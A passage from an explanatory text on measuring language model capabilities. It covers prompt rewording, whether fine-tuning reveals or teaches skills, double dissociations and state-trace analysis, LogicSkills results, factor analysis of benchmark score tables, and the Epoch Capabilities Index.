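| Qwen-3 4B, TruthfulQA | 16.9% | 35.7% | 63.0% |
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | 25.0% | 38.3% | 49.2% |
| GPT-4o, SimpleQA | 7.6% | 19.8% | 31.0% |
| Qwen-3 4B, SimpleQA | 0.5% | 1.7% | 4.3% |

The study argues that one correct answer is strong evidence of knowledge, because the models write their answers freely and could name thousands of cities when asked for the capital of France. This argument is convincing for SimpleQA, where GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o each gained about 11 points. It is less convincing for TruthfulQA, because a question about whether a popular belief is true has only a few likely answers. Qwen-3 4B gained 27 points on TruthfulQA but fewer than 3 on SimpleQA, possibly because it had more partial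 knowledge of misconceptions or more chances to guess.

Grading errors also accumulate across wordings. If a grader wrongly accepted 2% of incorrect answers, independently each time, a model that failed all eight wordings of a question would still have a 15% chance of appearing able to answer it. The study reduced this risk by requiring at least three of four AI judges to agree.

Some of the hidden knowledge may be answers that a model declined to give. On a subset of SimpleQA, GPT-3.5 attempted 49% of the questions. When it had to paraphrase each question first, it attempted 81%, and its correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3% of all questions. Its wrong answers rose much more, from 39.5% to 68.2%, so a smaller share of its attempted answers were correct.

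### Revealing a skill or teaching it

Fine-tuning, or further training on a particular kind of example, can raise a score far more than rewording can. Suppose P gets 5% of a new set of puzzles right, trains on 1,000 similar puzzles with solutions, and then gets 90% of fresh ones right. P can now solve them, but the gain doesn't show whether it could before. Giving every model the same training before a test makes comparisons fairer, but it still doesn't show what each model could do before that training.

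The type of training is a poor guide. People often assume that training on demonstrations brings out existing skills and that reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, creates new ones. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, reject this division. Demonstrations can contain solutions that the model would never have found, while reinforcement learning may only make existing solutions more frequent. When training keeps the model close to its original behaviour, they write the ideal result as

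q(y) ∝ p₀(y) exp(R(y)/β)

where p₀(y) is the original probability of response y, q(y) is its probability after training, R(y) is its reward, and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model.

Suppose a model originally solves a puzzle once in 1,000 attempts. Correct answers earn a reward of 1, others earn 0, and β is 0.1. The formula multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, which raises the probability of a correct answer from 0.1% to 96%. An observer who had tested the original model once would probably think training had created the ability, although training had only made a rare success common.

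Li and Liu's criterion is whether the original model could produce the behaviour within a practical budget of attempts and computation. A budget is necessary because a language model gives some probability to almost any text, including every correct answer. The same gain from fine-tuning can therefore count as revealing a skill if the budget is 10,000 attempts and as teaching it if the budget is ten. An evaluator can apply the criterion by running many attempts before fine-tuning and checking whether the successes exceed chance. If no attempt succeeds, the model may still have had the skill, but ordinary sampling did not elicit it.

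Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, instead measure how much information a model absorbs during fine-tuning. Before the model trains on each example, they record its loss ℓᵢ, the number of bits needed to encode the correct answer using the model's predictions. Confident correct predictions need few bits and surprises need many. After n examples, they calculate

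EDL = Σℓᵢ − n·L

where L is the trained model's average loss on new examples. The result, the excess description length, is the information in the training answers that the model has turned into better predictions.

Two models could have identical scores before and after training but learn at different speeds. For example, both might start by guessing among four options, a loss of 2 bits per example, and finish at 0.2 bits after 1,000 examples. If one stays at 2 bits for 20 examples and then drops straight to 0.2, its loss above that final level totals 36 bits. If the other improves steadily throughout, its total is about 900 bits. The first model probably had most of the skill before training, while the second probably had to learn it.

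The measure ignores learning that doesn't help with new examples, so the total is close to zero if the training answers are random. Learning the answer format does count, but it shows up as a brief burst at the start. The quick learner's 36 bits might therefore reflect little more than learning to reply with a letter.

A low total does not prove that the model already had the skill. Donoway and colleagues point out that a single example can sometimes eliminate many bits of uncertainty about the rule behind the answers. The total also depends on the training method, so one that updates the model very slowly could make an existing skill look like a new one.

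Other measurements can help explain such a gap. *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* found that training models to follow instructions improved their performance on language tasks without significantly changing the internal measure of linguistic ability. One would expect this result if the training had mainly made existing knowledge easier to use. For P, an evaluator could train a second copy on unrelated problems in the same answer format. If this copy also improved greatly at scheduling, the original 5% would be due more to trouble with the format than to an inability to schedule.

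## Opposite strengths on two tasks as evidence of separate abilities

Model P does better than model Q on word problems but worse on scheduling puzzles. Neuropsychologists look for the same pattern in people with brain injuries. When a test-taker does well on one task and badly on another, they call it a dissociation, and when a second test-taker shows the reverse, they call it a double dissociation. Many researchers have treated a double dissociation as the best behavioural evidence for separate abilities.

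Davies (2010), in *Double Dissociation*, describes a famous example of two patients with opposite memory problems. After surgery on both temporal lobes, HM could not commit new events to long-term memory, but he could still repeat six digits in order. This fitted the leading theory of the 1960s, in which information reaches long-term memory only through short-term memory. HM had apparently lost the later stage. Elizabeth Warrington and Tim Shallice then studied KF, who had a severe head injury. When he heard two digits, he could recall only the first, yet he learned new pairs of words normally. The theory could not explain this, and Shallice at first thought the case was impossible. Researchers came to favour theories in which information can reach long-term memory without passing through the short-term store for digits and words.

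### Why the reversal matters

A single dissociation, in which someone does well on one task but poorly on another, may show only that the second task is harder. In Shallice's example, a patient can read common words but not rare ones. This doesn't imply that people have separate abilities for reading common and rare words.

An injury that affects a single ability can make a patient appear to have lost one skill and kept another. Suppose an injury lowers a patient's only relevant ability from 3 to 1. Under the item response formula, the patient's score falls from 99% to 95% on a task of difficulty −2, and from 88% to 50% on a task of difficulty 1.

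Finding a second patient with the opposite profile does not always solve the problem. These two imaginary patients differ only in how badly an injury has damaged the one ability that both tasks need:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patient A, mild damage | 95% | 75% |
| Patient B, severe damage | 20% | 40% |

A can do better on task 1 than on task 2, while B shows the opposite pattern, even if both tasks depend on a single ability. This can happen if task 1 stays easy until damage to that ability is severe and then becomes nearly impossible, while performance on task 2 declines steadily. A sign of this is that A scores higher than B on both tasks.

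Shallice's stricter pattern requires patient A to score higher than patient B on one task and lower on the other. A single ability cannot produce this if having more of it never lowers a score. Neither difference can be due to chance, and each patient must take both tasks under the same conditions. P and Q's scores fit the pattern, but Q's lead on scheduling was small enough to be due to chance.

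### One system with both patterns

The stricter pattern rules out a single varying ability, but it does not show that each task has an ability of its own. Most tasks need several. Suppose that word problems and scheduling puzzles both need calculation and keeping track of conditions, in different proportions:

word problems = 2 × calculation + tracking

scheduling = calculation + 2 × tracking

Suppose the score on word problems is twice a model's calculation ability plus its tracking ability, and the score on scheduling is its calculation ability plus twice its tracking ability. Model P, with 2 units of calculation and 1 of tracking, scores 5 on word problems and 4 on scheduling. Model Q, with 1 unit of calculation and 2 of tracking, scores 4 and 5. The two models show a perfect double dissociation, even though both tasks use both abilities.

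Two people can show opposite strengths on two tasks even when the tasks don't depend on separate abilities. Shallice imagines two people with blind spots in different places. One can see at 9 degrees from the centre of the visual field but not at 15, and the reverse is true of the other. It would make little sense to credit people with separate abilities for seeing at 9 and 15 degrees.

Kim Plunkett and Stephan Bandelow produced a double dissociation in a small neural network that had no separate routes for regular and irregular verbs. They trained the network to form plurals and past tenses, then made 13,720 copies and removed a random 1% of the connections from each. In 126 copies, performance on regular verbs stayed at or above 95% of normal while performance on irregular verbs fell to half of normal or worse. One copy showed the reverse.

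A random pair of these copies had about a 1.3 in a million chance of showing the double dissociation. But 13,720 copies make about 94 million pairs, so searching them all would turn up 126 double dissociations. Researchers who test many people and then pick out unusual patients also risk finding one by chance, as does anyone who searches a leaderboard for two models with opposite strengths.

### Davies's reply

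Davies accepts that the inference from a double dissociation to separate abilities is logically invalid. He denies that this is a special weakness, because no scientific theory follows deductively from its evidence. A double dissociation supports an inference to the best explanation, and networks like Plunkett and Bandelow's add rival explanations to the list. If T₁ is a theory with one system, T₂ a theory with two, and D the double dissociation, Bayes' theorem gives

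P(T₂|D) / P(T₁|D) = [P(D|T₂) / P(D|T₁)] × [P(T₂) / P(T₁)]

Suppose a network with two routes produced the pattern in 13 of every million random pairs, ten times as often as the network with one route. Observing the pattern would multiply the odds in favour of two routes by ten. If other evidence had put those odds at 1 to 20, they would rise to 1 to 2, so one route would still be more likely.

This reply also suggests that reporting all the cases would correct for selecting cases after the fact. In the one-route network, one kind of dissociation was 126 times as common as the other. Plunkett and Bandelow would expect a more even balance from a network with two routes, so the full count is better evidence about the structure than the best pair is.

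### State-trace analysis

A double dissociation compares two test-takers, while state-trace analysis compares many test-takers or conditions by plotting each one's score on one task against its score on the other. If both scores depend on a single ability, and more of that ability never lowers either score, the points must lie on one curve that never turns downwards. *In Search of the Factors Behind Naive Sentence Judgments*, which applies the method to people's ratings of sentences, explains that points produced by several processes are very unlikely to lie on one such curve.

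The method can find a second ability even when nothing looks like a dissociation. Suppose an evaluator tests a small model and a large one, with and without room to write out their working:

| | Word problems | Scheduling |
|---|---|---|
| Small model, answers at once | 50% | 40% |
| Small model, writes out working | 60% | 65% |
| Large model, answers at once | 75% | 55% |
| Large model, writes out working | 85% | 80% |

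Models score higher on both tasks when they are larger and when they write out their working. But when the results are ordered by word-problem score, from 50% to 85%, the scheduling scores are 40%, 65%, 55% and 80%. If the differences are larger than noise, no single ability could produce that order.

If the 65% were 48% instead, writing out the working would raise the small model's scheduling score by 8 points and the large model's by 25. All four points would then lie on one rising curve, even though some observers would take the unequal gains as a sign of a special ability in the large model. *Evidence for a multidimensional account of cognitive and affective theory of mind* reports that many well-known dissociations in psychology have disappeared in this way. They had depended on the assumption that scores rise in a straight line with ability.

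Neither result is conclusive. If the points don't fall on a single curve, there may be two abilities, or, as *State-trace analysis meets personality measurement* notes, the assumption that more ability never lowers a score may be wrong. Points on a single curve may still reflect several abilities that always change together, a possibility that *Multiple latent variables but functionally dependent output mappings* discusses. For example, if developers improved mathematics and planning in step with each new model, the two abilities would produce one smooth curve.

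A broken curve also doesn't identify the second variable. Differences in skill with multiple-choice questions would break the curve, as would differences in planning. The same question applies to the small second dimension that Epoch AI found in its benchmark table.

### Test-takers with different training

Neuropsychologists assume that all patients' minds had the same basic parts before injury, and that an injury can remove parts but not add new ones. Models P and Q, by contrast, were never copies of one system. If P was trained on more word problems and Q on more timetables, the models will have opposite strengths whether the tasks use one ability or several. Similarly, two students who each learned a different half of a French vocabulary list will have opposite strengths on tests of the two halves, but this wouldn't show that each half needs its own ability.

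Researchers can follow the original reasoning more closely by damaging copies of one model. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes simulated injuries that disrupted particular language functions, such as grammatical fluency. It also describes the model's language generation as densely entangled and distributed, so a specific deficit does not necessarily mean that the model has a separate part for that function.

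*Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients and Where They Don't* (2026) instead compares patients with a model whose design is known to lack some component. One proposed application is to compare models trained only on text with models trained on speech, to see whether people have separate routes for reading by spelling and by sound. This method uses models to study the human mind, and it works only if the missing component, rather than some other difference, explains the results.

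### Language and thought

Mahowald, Blank, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2023) made the best-known claim of a dissociation in language models in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*. They distinguished knowing the rules and patterns of a language (formal linguistic competence) from using language in the world (functional linguistic competence), which draws on reasoning, factual knowledge and an understanding of other people. They judged that models were surprisingly good at formal competence but unreliable at functional competence.

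The distinction between the two competences is based on evidence that they use different mechanisms in the human brain. According to *Large Language Models* (2023), people with aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage, can have poor grammar and still solve logic puzzles or compose music. Leivada, Dentella and Murphy (2023), in *The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models*, object that separate mechanisms in adults would not show that language and thought develop separately. Language may also shape kinds of thinking that the tests given to people with aphasia leave out.

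The models themselves showed only a single dissociation. They did better on grammar than on reasoning, as one would expect if grammar were simply easier to learn from text. That contrast has since weakened. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) note that later training methods have markedly improved reasoning, though they still consider functional skills such as reasoning harder to acquire than formal ones such as grammar.

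*FAC2E* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) also used this distinction, sorting existing benchmarks into language and cognition. It found that open models trailed proprietary ones especially on cognition, though this too could be because the cognition benchmarks were harder.

Hanna and colleagues looked inside five models of 2 to 8 billion parameters for a formal–functional split. They used five formal tasks, such as subject-verb agreement, and five functional ones, such as naming a country's capital. For each task they searched for a circuit, a small set of internal connections that can almost reproduce the model's performance without the rest. To test a circuit for agreement, they gave the model "The keys on the cabinet" but fed every connection outside the circuit the activity produced by "The key on the cabinet". If the model still preferred "are" to "is", the circuit contained most of what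 the task needed. They scored this as

F = (m_C − m_∅) / (m − m_∅)

where m is the intact model's performance, m_∅ its performance when the altered sentence replaces the original throughout, and m_C its performance with only the circuit left intact. They made each circuit large enough to reach 0.85 on its own task, then measured how many connections the circuits shared and how well each one performed the other tasks.

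| Median for pairs of different tasks | Share of connections in common | Performance on the other task (F) |
|---|---|---|
| Both formal | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Both functional | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on the direction |

Two formal tasks shared hardly more connections than a formal and a functional task did, which gives little support to the distinction between formal and functional competence. The performance scores do separate the two groups, but a typical formal circuit recovered only 11% of the model's performance on another formal task. That is weak evidence that formal competence is one ability.

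Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, found a clearer separation between language and arithmetic in five models. The models used similar circuits to calculate 2 × 1 + 3 whether it was written in digits or words, but a different circuit to write the expression out in words without solving it. The separation therefore did not come from the wording of the input. Kisako and colleagues warn that a few important connections may serve several tasks, so circuits with little overlap are not necessarily independent.

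### Three skills in logic

The LogicSkills benchmark tests three skills that logic courses teach. Rabern, Mondorf and Plank (2026), in *LogicSkills*, gave nine models 1,500 problems:

- Symbolisation (600 problems) means translating a sentence into logical notation. "All raths are uffish" becomes ∀x(Fx → Gx).
- Validity (600 problems) means picking out which of six conclusions must follow from some premises.
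- Countermodel construction (300 problems) means showing that an argument is invalid by describing a small imaginary world in which the premises are true and the conclusion false.

Half of the symbolisation and validity problems were in English and half used nonsense words. An automated theorem prover checked the formulas and countermodels. These are the scores with both vocabularies combined:

| Model | Validity | Symbolisation | Countermodels |
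|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 96% | 84% | 89% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95% | 78% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95% | 74% | 42% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 73% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 85% | 67% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 72B | 80% | 80% | 15% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 79% | 80% | 35% |
| Phi-4 | 77% | 54% | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46% | 14% | 0% |

Rabern and colleagues conclude that most of the models judge validity by surface patterns instead of logical rules. The low countermodel scores alone are weak evidence for this, because building a countermodel may be harder than choosing from a list. Qwen3-32B did well on all three skills and wrote on average 7.5 times as much reasoning as the other models, so the others might have done better if they had written more. The other models also did about as well with nonsense words as with English, which is evidence against their relying on familiar meanings.

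The table also shows a double dissociation that Rabern and colleagues do not discuss. Gemini beat DeepSeek by 16 points on validity and trailed it by 21 on countermodels. Both gaps are more than six standard errors from zero, large enough to remain significant after correcting for a search through every pair of models and skills. A single logical ability cannot explain both gaps if having more of it never lowers a score.

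Formatting might explain DeepSeek's lead over Gemini in building countermodels. DeepSeek built 64 more correct countermodels than Gemini, which failed on 260. The lead would disappear if about a quarter of Gemini's failures were correct answers that the checking program could not read. Across all nine models, 27% of the failed countermodels were malformed or incomplete. Checking Gemini's raw answers would show whether formatting explains the gap.

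A training experiment avoids comparing different companies' models. Rabern and colleagues trained copies of a small Llama model on 100,000 examples of symbolisation, 100,000 of countermodels, or both sets together. These are the changes in score, in points:

| Training | Symbolisation | Countermodels | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolisation | +80.7 | 0.0 | −4.3 |
| Countermodels | −3.0 | +15.7 | −6.4 |
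| Both | +84.0 | +25.6 | −5.7 |

The first two copies differ only in their training and form a double dissociation, so the model can evidently learn either skill without the other. The skills are not entirely independent, though, since adding symbolisation examples raised the gain on countermodels from 15.7 to 25.6 points.

Neither skill made the model better at judging validity, although a logic textbook would present both as ways to judge it. This result is better evidence for Rabern and colleagues' conclusion than the low countermodel scores are. However, it comes from one small model, and narrow training can make a model worse at following other instructions.

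### Whether a task tests the same ability in a model

A logic teacher may reasonably expect a student who judges validity well to be able to find counterexamples. Leivada, Dentella and Günther (2024), in *Evaluating the Language Abilities of Large Language Models vs. Humans*, object to applying such expectations to language models. They compare a model that succeeds on one task to a clock that shows the right time at one moment but may have stopped.

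Their objection grew out of a dispute over grammar. Dentella and colleagues had asked 80 people and three OpenAI models whether sentences were grammatical, and the people did better. Jennifer Hu and colleagues replied that the models nearly always gave the grammatical sentence in a pair the higher probability. Leivada and colleagues answered that people can judge one sentence at a time, so they looked for a probability cut-off that would separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. In Hu and Frank's data for 13 models, the best cut-off classified only 55% to 61% of sentences correctly, where guessing would give about 50%.

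This is a harsh test of grammar, because length and rare words also lower a sentence's probability. Comparing two nearly identical sentences removes most of that influence. Leivada and colleagues anticipate this defence and reply that people need no such comparison. Their reply is a good reason to doubt that the models judge grammar as people do, but a weaker reason to doubt that they track it at all.

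The clock comparison shows that one success does not prove an ability, but successes still count as evidence. A clock that is right at fifty random moments is almost certainly working. Davies's account of dissociations also applies here. A link between a task and an ability is a hypothesis, and researchers can test it by checking the task's convergent validity in models, as they did in people.

Leivada and colleagues also apply their rule to failures, saying that a poor result on one task does not predict failure on every other task. Gemini's 13% on countermodels is therefore not enough to show that its 95% on validity came from surface patterns.

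## Extracting common factors from a table of scores

While a double dissociation involves two tasks, factor analysis uses all the benchmarks on a leaderboard together, and there may be dozens. Charles Spearman developed the method in 1904 to separate what people's results on different tests have in common from what is specific to each test. Researchers now apply it to tables with a row for each language model and a column for each benchmark, to see whether a few unmeasured variables, called factors, could explain why scores on some benchmarks rise and fall together.

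### Preparing the table

Such a table is mostly blank because nobody runs every model on every benchmark. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected public scores for 188 models and 316 benchmarks, and found scores for only 7.6% of the model-benchmark pairs. Some rows were the same model at different settings, and some columns were versions of the same benchmark. Zeng and Papailiopoulos kept only one from each set of near-copies, because near-copies tend to have similar scores and could produce a factor that reflects only repetition. They also dropped models with fewer than 15 scores and benchmarks with fewer than 8. That left 84 models and 133 benchmarks, with scores in 23.3% of the cells.

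Analysts often convert percentages to log-odds, because percentages compress the differences between models that score near 0 or 100%. They then rescale each column to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that benchmarks with widely spread scores do not get more weight. The choice of transformation may not matter much. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's known scores and predicted them from the rest, the median error was 4.62 points with log-odds and 4.66 with a transformation that kept only the models' rank order.

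Some methods need a complete table, so the analyst has to fill the blanks with estimates. Epoch AI, for example, estimated missing scores from those of the five most similar models. Such estimates follow the pattern in the known scores, so they can make that pattern look stronger than it is. In Zeng and Papailiopoulos's completed table, all 133 benchmarks depended positively on one main dimension. In the real scores alone, 131 of them still correlated positively with the models' positions on that dimension, so the estimates had not created the pattern.

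The next step is to correlate every pair of columns. Epoch AI found an overall median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. Scores on a mathematics benchmark therefore predict how models rank on a coding benchmark almost as well as they predict how models rank on another mathematics benchmark.

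These correlations depend on which models were scored on both tests. Epoch AI required only five models in common, and with five models, swapping two adjacent models in one ranking lowers a perfect rank correlation to 0.9. A wide range of release dates also raises correlations. One of the benchmarks has scores for models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would put those two in the same order.

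### Loadings and residuals

The factor model treats a model's rescaled score x on a benchmark as a weighted sum of factors plus an error:

x = λ₁f₁ + λ₂f₂ + … + ε

Here f₁ and f₂ are the model's levels on the factors, and λ₁ and λ₂ are the benchmark's loadings, which are the same for every model. The error ε includes random noise and anything specific to that benchmark.

Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, set out what this implies for the correlations. If the factors are uncorrelated with one another and with the errors, and the errors are uncorrelated across benchmarks, the correlation between benchmarks i and j is

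r_ij = λ_i1 λ_j1 + λ_i2 λ_j2 + …

With a single factor, the predicted correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings. Suppose three imaginary benchmarks load on one factor: word problems at 0.9, scheduling puzzles at 0.8 and seating plans at 0.7.

| Pair of benchmarks | Correlation implied by one factor | Observed correlation | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word problems and scheduling | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | 0.72 | 0 |
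| Word problems and seating plans | 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 | 0.63 | 0 |
| Scheduling and seating plans | 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.24 |

Scores on scheduling and seating plans correlate more strongly than the first factor can explain. A second factor on which both load at about 0.49 would account for the remaining correlation of 0.24, since 0.49 × 0.49 = 0.24. This second factor might be an ability to satisfy several constraints at once, but a shared multiple-choice format would leave the same residual.

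Three benchmarks are too few to establish even this much, because a single factor with loadings of about 0.75, 0.96 and 0.84 would reproduce all three observed correlations. A fourth benchmark can rule out a single factor. If delivery routes correlated at 0.54 with word problems, 0.48 with scheduling and 0.42 with seating plans, no four loadings on one factor would fit all six correlations.

The squared loading is the share of a benchmark's variation that the factor explains. For scheduling, that share is 0.64 with one factor and 0.88 with both. The remaining 0.12, which statisticians call the benchmark's uniqueness, could include a real ability that no other benchmark in the table requires. Factor analysis cannot detect such an ability because it uses only the variation that benchmarks share.

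### How many factors to keep

Even a table of random numbers has some correlations, and an analyst can extract factors from them. Parallel analysis, which John Horn proposed in 1965, therefore uses random tables as a baseline. The analyst computes the score table's eigenvalues, which measure how much variation lies along its strongest direction, its next strongest and so on, where 1 is the variation of a single benchmark. The analyst then does the same for many random tables of the same size. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) uses 500 random tables and keeps a factor only if its eigenvalue exceeds 95% of the corresponding random ones.

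Suppose a table of ten benchmarks has leading eigenvalues of 5.1, 1.7 and 1.1, and the corresponding thresholds from the random tables are 1.9, 1.6 and 1.4. Parallel analysis would keep the first two factors. Henry Kaiser's older rule, which keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above 1, would also keep the third.

Parallel analysis can also be wrong. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) cites an error rate of about a quarter. The method also leaves some borderline decisions to the analyst. For example, Kearns kept five factors even though a sixth was slightly above the random level after controlling for model size.

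Zeng and Papailiopoulos instead chose two factors, the number that best predicted hidden scores. Choosing the number this way guards against fitting noise, but it can miss a real factor that affects only a few benchmarks, because a sparse table may not contain enough scores to estimate it.

### General ability or two abilities

Once the number of factors is fixed, the same correlations still allow different loadings. Here are two descriptions of one mathematics benchmark and one language benchmark:

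| | General ability | Lean towards mathematics | Mathematical ability | Language ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics benchmark | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| Language benchmark | 0.8 | −0.3 | 0.35 | 0.78 |

With general ability and a lean, the correlation is 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.55. With separate mathematical and language abilities, it is 0.78 × 0.35 + 0.35 × 0.78, which is also 0.55 if the inputs are not rounded first. The two descriptions explain the same share of each benchmark's variation. Adding more models or benchmarks would not help to choose between them, because switching from one to the other only rotates the axes.

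An analyst therefore picks a rotation for convenience. Varimax, a common choice, keeps the factors uncorrelated while pushing each one towards a few large loadings and many small ones. Oblimin lets the factors correlate, which is more realistic if models that are good at mathematics also tend to be good at language. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) also allows correlated abilities, and anchors their interpretation with four benchmarks that each target a distinct skill.

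A confirmatory analysis reduces this freedom because the analyst decides in advance which items may load on which factors. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) uses the subject areas that MMLU's designers chose. It objects that factors found by exploration are a product of the analysis rather than a hypothesis the data can reject.

### Principal components and item responses

Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varies most between models, then the one that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. Unlike factor analysis, it has no separate error term, so its components include variation specific to one benchmark along with variation the benchmarks share.

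A single factor with loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 on the three benchmarks explains 65% of their variance (the average of the squared loadings), while the first principal component explains 76%. Both percentages describe the same correlations, so a study that reports a higher percentage than another has not necessarily found a stronger common ability.

Maimon and colleagues tried both methods on 60 models and 44 tasks, and compared the results with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. Models' average factor scores had a rank correlation of 0.73 with their Arena ratings, while their average principal component scores had a correlation of only 0.28. But the comparison covered just 13 models, and a plain average of the task scores had a higher correlation than either, at about 0.86.

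Both methods usually start from one score per benchmark. Multidimensional item response theory uses the answers to individual items. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) describes it as replacing the single ability θ with a list of abilities and giving each item a loading on each of them. With two abilities, a common form is

P(correct) = σ(k₁θ₁ + k₂θ₂ − δ)

where k₁ and k₂ are the item's loadings and δ is its difficulty. The sum allows strength in one ability to make up for weakness in the other. On an item with both loadings at 1 and a difficulty of 0, a model with abilities of 3 and −1 would have the same 88% chance as a model with 1 and 1.

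If the item needs both abilities at once, the analyst can instead multiply the probabilities for each ability. This gives the uneven model a 26% chance of answering correctly and the balanced model a 53% chance.

### Three factors, then one

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) is an early analysis of this kind. It covered 29 models, most from the GPT-3 era, and 27 tasks from HELM, a broad collection of language tests. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. Three factors explained 82% of the variance, and the researchers interpreted them as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling (the ability to predict text).

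The loadings mostly fitted those names. School mathematics problems loaded at 0.96 on reasoning, summaries of news articles at 0.91 on comprehension, and text prediction on tweets at 1.00 on language modelling. Some loadings did not fit, such as those of a set of deductive reasoning problems, which loaded slightly more on comprehension (0.44) than on reasoning (0.40).

The factor model fitted poorly, with a Tucker–Lewis index of 0.61, below the common minimum of 0.95. Burnell and colleagues noted this and obtained similar factors with a Bayesian method better suited to small samples. The sample also contained two outliers. Two versions of OpenAI's InstructGPT scored 3.6 and 3.1 standard deviations above average on reasoning, while the next-highest model scored 1.0. These two account for more than three quarters of the variation in the published reasoning scores, so the "reasoning" factor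 could largely reflect whatever distinguished them from the other 27 models.

Ilić and Gignac used far more models, starting with 3,862 from a public leaderboard in March 2024 and removing near-duplicates until 591 remained. Scores on their 12 tests had an average correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for tests of human mental abilities. They expected a general factor above four narrower abilities, including fluid reasoning and reading, but the statistical model with that structure produced negative variances, which are impossible.

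Parallel analysis then suggested a single factor, but a one-factor model did not fit well either (Tucker–Lewis index 0.81). Ilić and Gignac's final model had a general factor explaining 65.6% of the variance and a weaker factor for knowledge and reading. It also allowed three pairs of tests to correlate beyond what the factors explained. This model fit well (0.98), but they had revised it after seeing how earlier versions failed on the same data. Nine of the 12 tests also came from MMLU, so a shared source and format may have raised the correlations.

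The results are less contradictory than they look. Burnell and colleagues' three factors correlated with one another at 0.22 to 0.51, which a general factor could partly explain. Their tasks also included text prediction, which Ilić and Gignac did not test and at which some small InstructGPT models did very badly.

Later studies disagree on the number of factors. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found one factor explaining 75% of the variance, and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found one component explaining 90%. Maimon and colleagues found eight factors.

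| Analysis | Models | Tests | Factors or components | Basis for the number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 3 | Balance of fit and simplicity |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 1 general, 1 narrower | Fit of successive models |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | 8 | Eigenvalues above 1 and 85% of variance |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 1 | Parallel analysis |
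| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 | 5 | 1 | Eigenvalues above 1 |
| Zeng and Papailiopoulos | 84 | 133 | 2 | Prediction of hidden scores |

Five well-known benchmarks that nearly all reward knowledge, mathematics or programming are unlikely to reveal a second factor. Maimon and colleagues found eight factors, but some are weakly supported. The highest loading they list for the factor they call social and ethical judgment is 0.38, so even the benchmark most closely related to that factor shares only 14% of its variation with it. However, the eight factors remained stable when Maimon and colleagues removed 30% of the models at random, which suggests that they are more than noise.

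### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index assumes from the start that one number per model is enough. Its method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who write the expected score as

score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and α its slope. They estimated C at 2.65 for GPT-5 and 1.77 for GPT-4o. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 2, these would give expected scores of 79% and 39%.

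Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. The fit uses only the available scores, so it can compare two models with no benchmarks in common, provided other models' scores link their benchmarks. The scale is arbitrary because the predictions stay the same if you add the same amount to every C and D, or double them all and halve the slopes. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It also requires at least four benchmark scores for each model.

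The mix of benchmarks affects what "capability" means here. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty would roughly double its influence, even though the questions would be the same.

The formula predicts most benchmark scores well, with some exceptions. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its index predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that the companies optimise for different things. Unlike a raw gap between coding and image scores, these errors are measured after adjusting for each benchmark's difficulty and slope.

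Epoch AI also calculates separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, on the same scale as the general index. A model with a general index of 155 and a mathematics index of 160 does as well in mathematics as one would expect from a model with a general index of 160. The shared scale makes gaps between subjects easier to interpret than gaps between percentage scores. However, some of these indices are based on only two benchmarks.

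### The Claudiness component

Epoch AI ran a principal component analysis on the scores behind the index to see what a single number leaves out. The analysis used benchmarks from 2023 onwards and models with at least eight scores. The main component accounted for about half the variance. Its largest weights were all positive, ranging from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, to 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath.

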